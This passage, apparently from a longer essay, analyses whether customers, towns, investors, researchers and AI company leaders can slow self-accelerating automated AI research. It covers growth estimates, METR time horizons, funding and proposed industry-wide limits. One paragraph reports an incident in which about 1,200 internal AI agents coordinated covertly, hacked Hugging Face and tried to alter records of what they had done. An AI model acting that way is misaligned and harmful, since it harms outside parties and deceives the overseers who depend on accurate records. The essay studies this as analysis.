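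Labor resistance might also grow if AI threatens more jobs, but each group of workers would lose leverage once AI could replace them during a strike. Contracts also adjust slowly to new technology. For example, the dockworkers' agreement runs until September 2030, even if cranes improve greatly before then.

The main difference from fertility is that rising incomes made small families more attractive, whereas a town that refuses a data center gives up more as AI gets more valuable. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or around $13 billion a year per gigawatt. For less than 1 percent of that yearly amount, the owner of a one-gigawatt campus could pay $10,000 a year to each of 10,000 households. Some towns would still refuse. In Ashville, Ohio, 81 percent of voters rejected a deal for two data centers. But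 developers can build elsewhere if enough other towns accept.

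## Which human choices reach the research loop inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project raises the most serious objection to the idea that human choices could slow AI-driven growth, which is that the software loop needs only a few users. An AI company can let its AI systems do research on computers it already has without a town's permission or any new customers. Parents who insist on a human teacher would then affect what people use AI for, but not how fast it improves.

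The objection is fully convincing only if the software loop can keep accelerating without more chips. If it needs more chips, companies need outside money to buy them, which gives customers and investors some influence. In either case, a few people inside the companies have to keep the loop running.

### How strong the loop has to be

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but further improvements are harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r* in the growth models, determine which effect is stronger.

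Each improvement in software becomes the growth in research effort for the next round. Suppose software improves by 1 percent. If *r* is 0.5, the next two improvements are 0.5 percent and 0.25 percent, and progress fades. If *r* is 1.4, they are 1.4 percent and about 2 percent, and progress accelerates. When the number of chips is fixed, *r* has to exceed 1 through software alone for progress to accelerate.

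The best-known estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Its central figures for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* works out what these figures imply once AI does all the research. On average, each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress about 31 percent faster, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate.

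| Doublings since full automation | Software efficiency compared with the start | Months elapsed | Pace of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 128 times | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 512 times | 17.2 | 11 times |

Progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that speed, what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. Taken literally, the formula reaches infinity less than two months later, so something has to stop the acceleration, as something had to stop the population curve.

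These estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent ranges for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last rules out fading progress. Ho and Whitfill use a crude measure of research effort, the number of people who published papers in an area. Computing power also grew rapidly in the years they studied. If that growth caused some of the improvement in software, *r* would be lower once companies stopped adding chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, and including them could make *r* higher.

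### What could hold the loop back

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't sustain an acceleration.

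*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which computing power and research labor are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. That limit is very high, since a year's progress would take about 12 days.

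The largest training runs can last three months or more, while the ninth doubling in the table takes about 15 days. To keep up that pace, companies would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or make training much shorter.

Even a large number of AI researchers might not make up for the abilities they lack. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that in the usual models, enough first-year computer science students can replace one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a chip produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

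The loop sustains itself only if the returns for capability and efficiency are both above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 percent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The loop sustains itself in 49 percent of simulations. This probably overstates the chance somewhat, because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

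These technical limits partly determine whose choices matter. Investors can stop a company from accelerating by refusing to fund more chips if its research needs ever more experiments, but not if it can keep accelerating on the chips it already has.

### How far automation has got

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach a working month in nine or ten months.

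The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could still be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift the projected date for reaching a horizon of one working month by a little over four months.

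AI is weaker at research that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on coding and mathematics by automatically checking its answers, but they can't easily check whether a new research direction is good.

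OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, needed no human help to finish 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). People therefore still had to step in on more than half of the tasks in both groups. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

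Automation already seems to be speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

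Speed can double without the loop becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They roughly estimate that the loop becomes self-sustaining when each extra point raises research productivity by 15 percent. They put the recent figure at about 9 percent. Even that may be too high, because it relies on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the figure appears to be rising.

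In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but still thinks the self-sustaining loop "could go either way". Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in computing power, which counts against the view that a shortage of chips already cancels the gains from extra research labor, though it could do so later. Davidson adds that automating all AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it then stopped accelerating.

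### The money for more chips

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two flat months don't establish a trend. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Customers therefore covered a little under half of its costs that quarter.

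Investors and large technology companies cover much of the rest of the AI industry's costs. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they invest more cash than their operations generate. To continue, they have to borrow, sell assets or use savings.

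Falling share prices show that investors can lose confidence. On November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

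Yet Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on November 19, in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it. Investors were still willing to pay for AI research while they were selling shares in chip companies.

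Less money would slow AI progress without stopping it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. Rising investment accounts for a factor of about 2.5 in that growth. If spending stopped rising, better hardware and software would still cut the cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in effective computing power would take about five years, compared with three on the current trend. The slowdown would be larger if new software methods work only on ever larger systems, as some evidence suggests.

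### How long the money would last

There is no public figure for how long the software loop could run without new money from investors, but a rough estimate is possible. If all $81 billion from the share sale went to Anthropic, and the company lost as much each quarter as OpenAI did in the third quarter of 2026, the money would last a little under two years. If those losses doubled every year, it would last about 14 months.

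A large acceleration would probably take longer than that. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 16 months after the share sale. If AI then did all the research and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right, a tenfold acceleration would take about 17 more months, or nearly three years in total. If losses continued at their recent rate, a company would need more revenue or another large round of financing before then.

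The companies that own the data centers have committed more. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed over $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That is about four years of spending at the 2026 rate. But the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, and companies in trouble can renegotiate contracts.

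Chips also keep working after investors lose interest. At $70 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $600 million a year, just over 1 percent of the roughly $50 billion it costs to build and equip. An owner who has already paid for the chips therefore has good reason to keep them running, even if rents fall sharply. If an AI company went bankrupt, another could rent its chips cheaply. A loss of funding would mostly stop growth in the number of chips, and might shift existing chips from research to work that earns money immediately.

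### Whether success removes the funding brake

In one respect, funding gets harder to find as AI grows. Investment by the four large companies rose by about 80 percent in a year. At that rate, it would exceed a tenth of American GDP in about two and a half years. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI investment might "run out of GDP" unless AI raises output quickly enough to pay for it. Rapid progress can also shorten the time each AI model earns money, as in the economic growth models where fast innovation discourages research.

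But investors decide by expected returns, so unlike parents, they are more likely to hold back when growth disappoints them. A clear acceleration would raise their expectations. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current revenue. They also think that if software could sustain its own acceleration, investing in chips and data would probably become more profitable, which would attract more money and speed up progress further.

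The need for funding therefore constrains AI research mainly before that research succeeds. The constraint is strongest now, while research still depends on people and new chips, and customers pay for less than half of OpenAI's costs. Buyers who refuse AI now could matter, because even small delays in using models would slow revenue and chip purchases. If they refuse only after AI has automated its own research and attracted new investors, they will probably be too late to stop it.

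### What researchers delegate and where they work

Most researchers have chosen to delegate a lot to AI. According to OpenAI's November figures, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

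People still make the larger decisions. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes staff who set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If they insisted on keeping this work, it would be a weak link in research. In Tadepalli's model, which uses an elasticity of 0.61, unlimited computing power raises research output at most sixfold when people keep half of the tasks, and at most about 370-fold when they keep a tenth. Keeping only the most important decisions would therefore do little to slow research unless those decisions made up a large share of the work.

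Some of this human control is a choice and some reflects the limits of current AI. METR's staff rejected the AI-designed tests because they weren't useful, and better tests would remove that reason. Distrust of AI could last longer. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its internal agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Instead, they coordinated on a makeshift message board, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. If delegating more work leads to more such incidents, managers may become more cautious as the loop speeds up. But they are also under pressure to save time, and reviewing the work of much faster systems would take more and more time.

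Researchers can also leave. The leading companies employ only thousands of them, so each has far more influence on the software loop than a customer or voter does. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The employees used their leverage to keep their leader, not to slow research. Several people who had left OpenAI earlier, partly over safety, founded Anthropic, which became one of its main competitors.

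A company can replace most people who leave. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and at that pace a company that lost a tenth of its staff would return to its previous size in five to eight weeks. Its best researchers might take much longer to replace, but all researchers will lose leverage as automation advances. Once AI systems can do expert research at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, and a few hundred resignations would have little effect on its research.

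### Restraint by one company or by all of them

Company leaders have the most direct control over the software loop. They can limit how much computing power goes to automated research, or stop that research. Delaying a model's release has less effect, because the company can still use the model internally to build the next one.

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the leading companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, according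 to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than give up human control. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns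 by trial and error. Such training can make a model much better at a task without improving how well it predicts text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more powerful system.

An agreement of this kind would have a target level, like von Foerster's "peoplo-stat" and unlike parents' decisions. It would also restrict companies more as AI became more capable, at least until they could demonstrate better safeguards. But the brake wouldn't be decentralized, because each company would hold back only if the others did. The companies would therefore need a common measure and a way to check each other's research. Competitors who agree to limit their products may also need government approval to avoid breaking antitrust law.

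A company that slows down alone falls far behind its rivals. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and one keeps doubling its time horizon every 3.6 months while the other slows to doubling every 7.2 months. After a year, the slower company's agents can handle tasks only about a third as long. Its customers can easily switch, as those who left ChatGPT did, and its investors and researchers may follow. AI as a whole will have slowed only if the rival relied on the slower company's discoveries.

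A pause also sets a company back further as the loop accelerates. At the start of the table above, a company that pauses for three months gives up less than one doubling of its software's efficiency. After nine doublings, the next takes about 12 days, so a company would give up at least eight doublings in the same pause. A company with a long lead could still pause without losing first place. An agreement would reduce the risk for companies that sign it, but only if the companies outside it are far enough behind. In May 2026, an estimate cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* put the best models with downloadable weights just four months behind the leaders.
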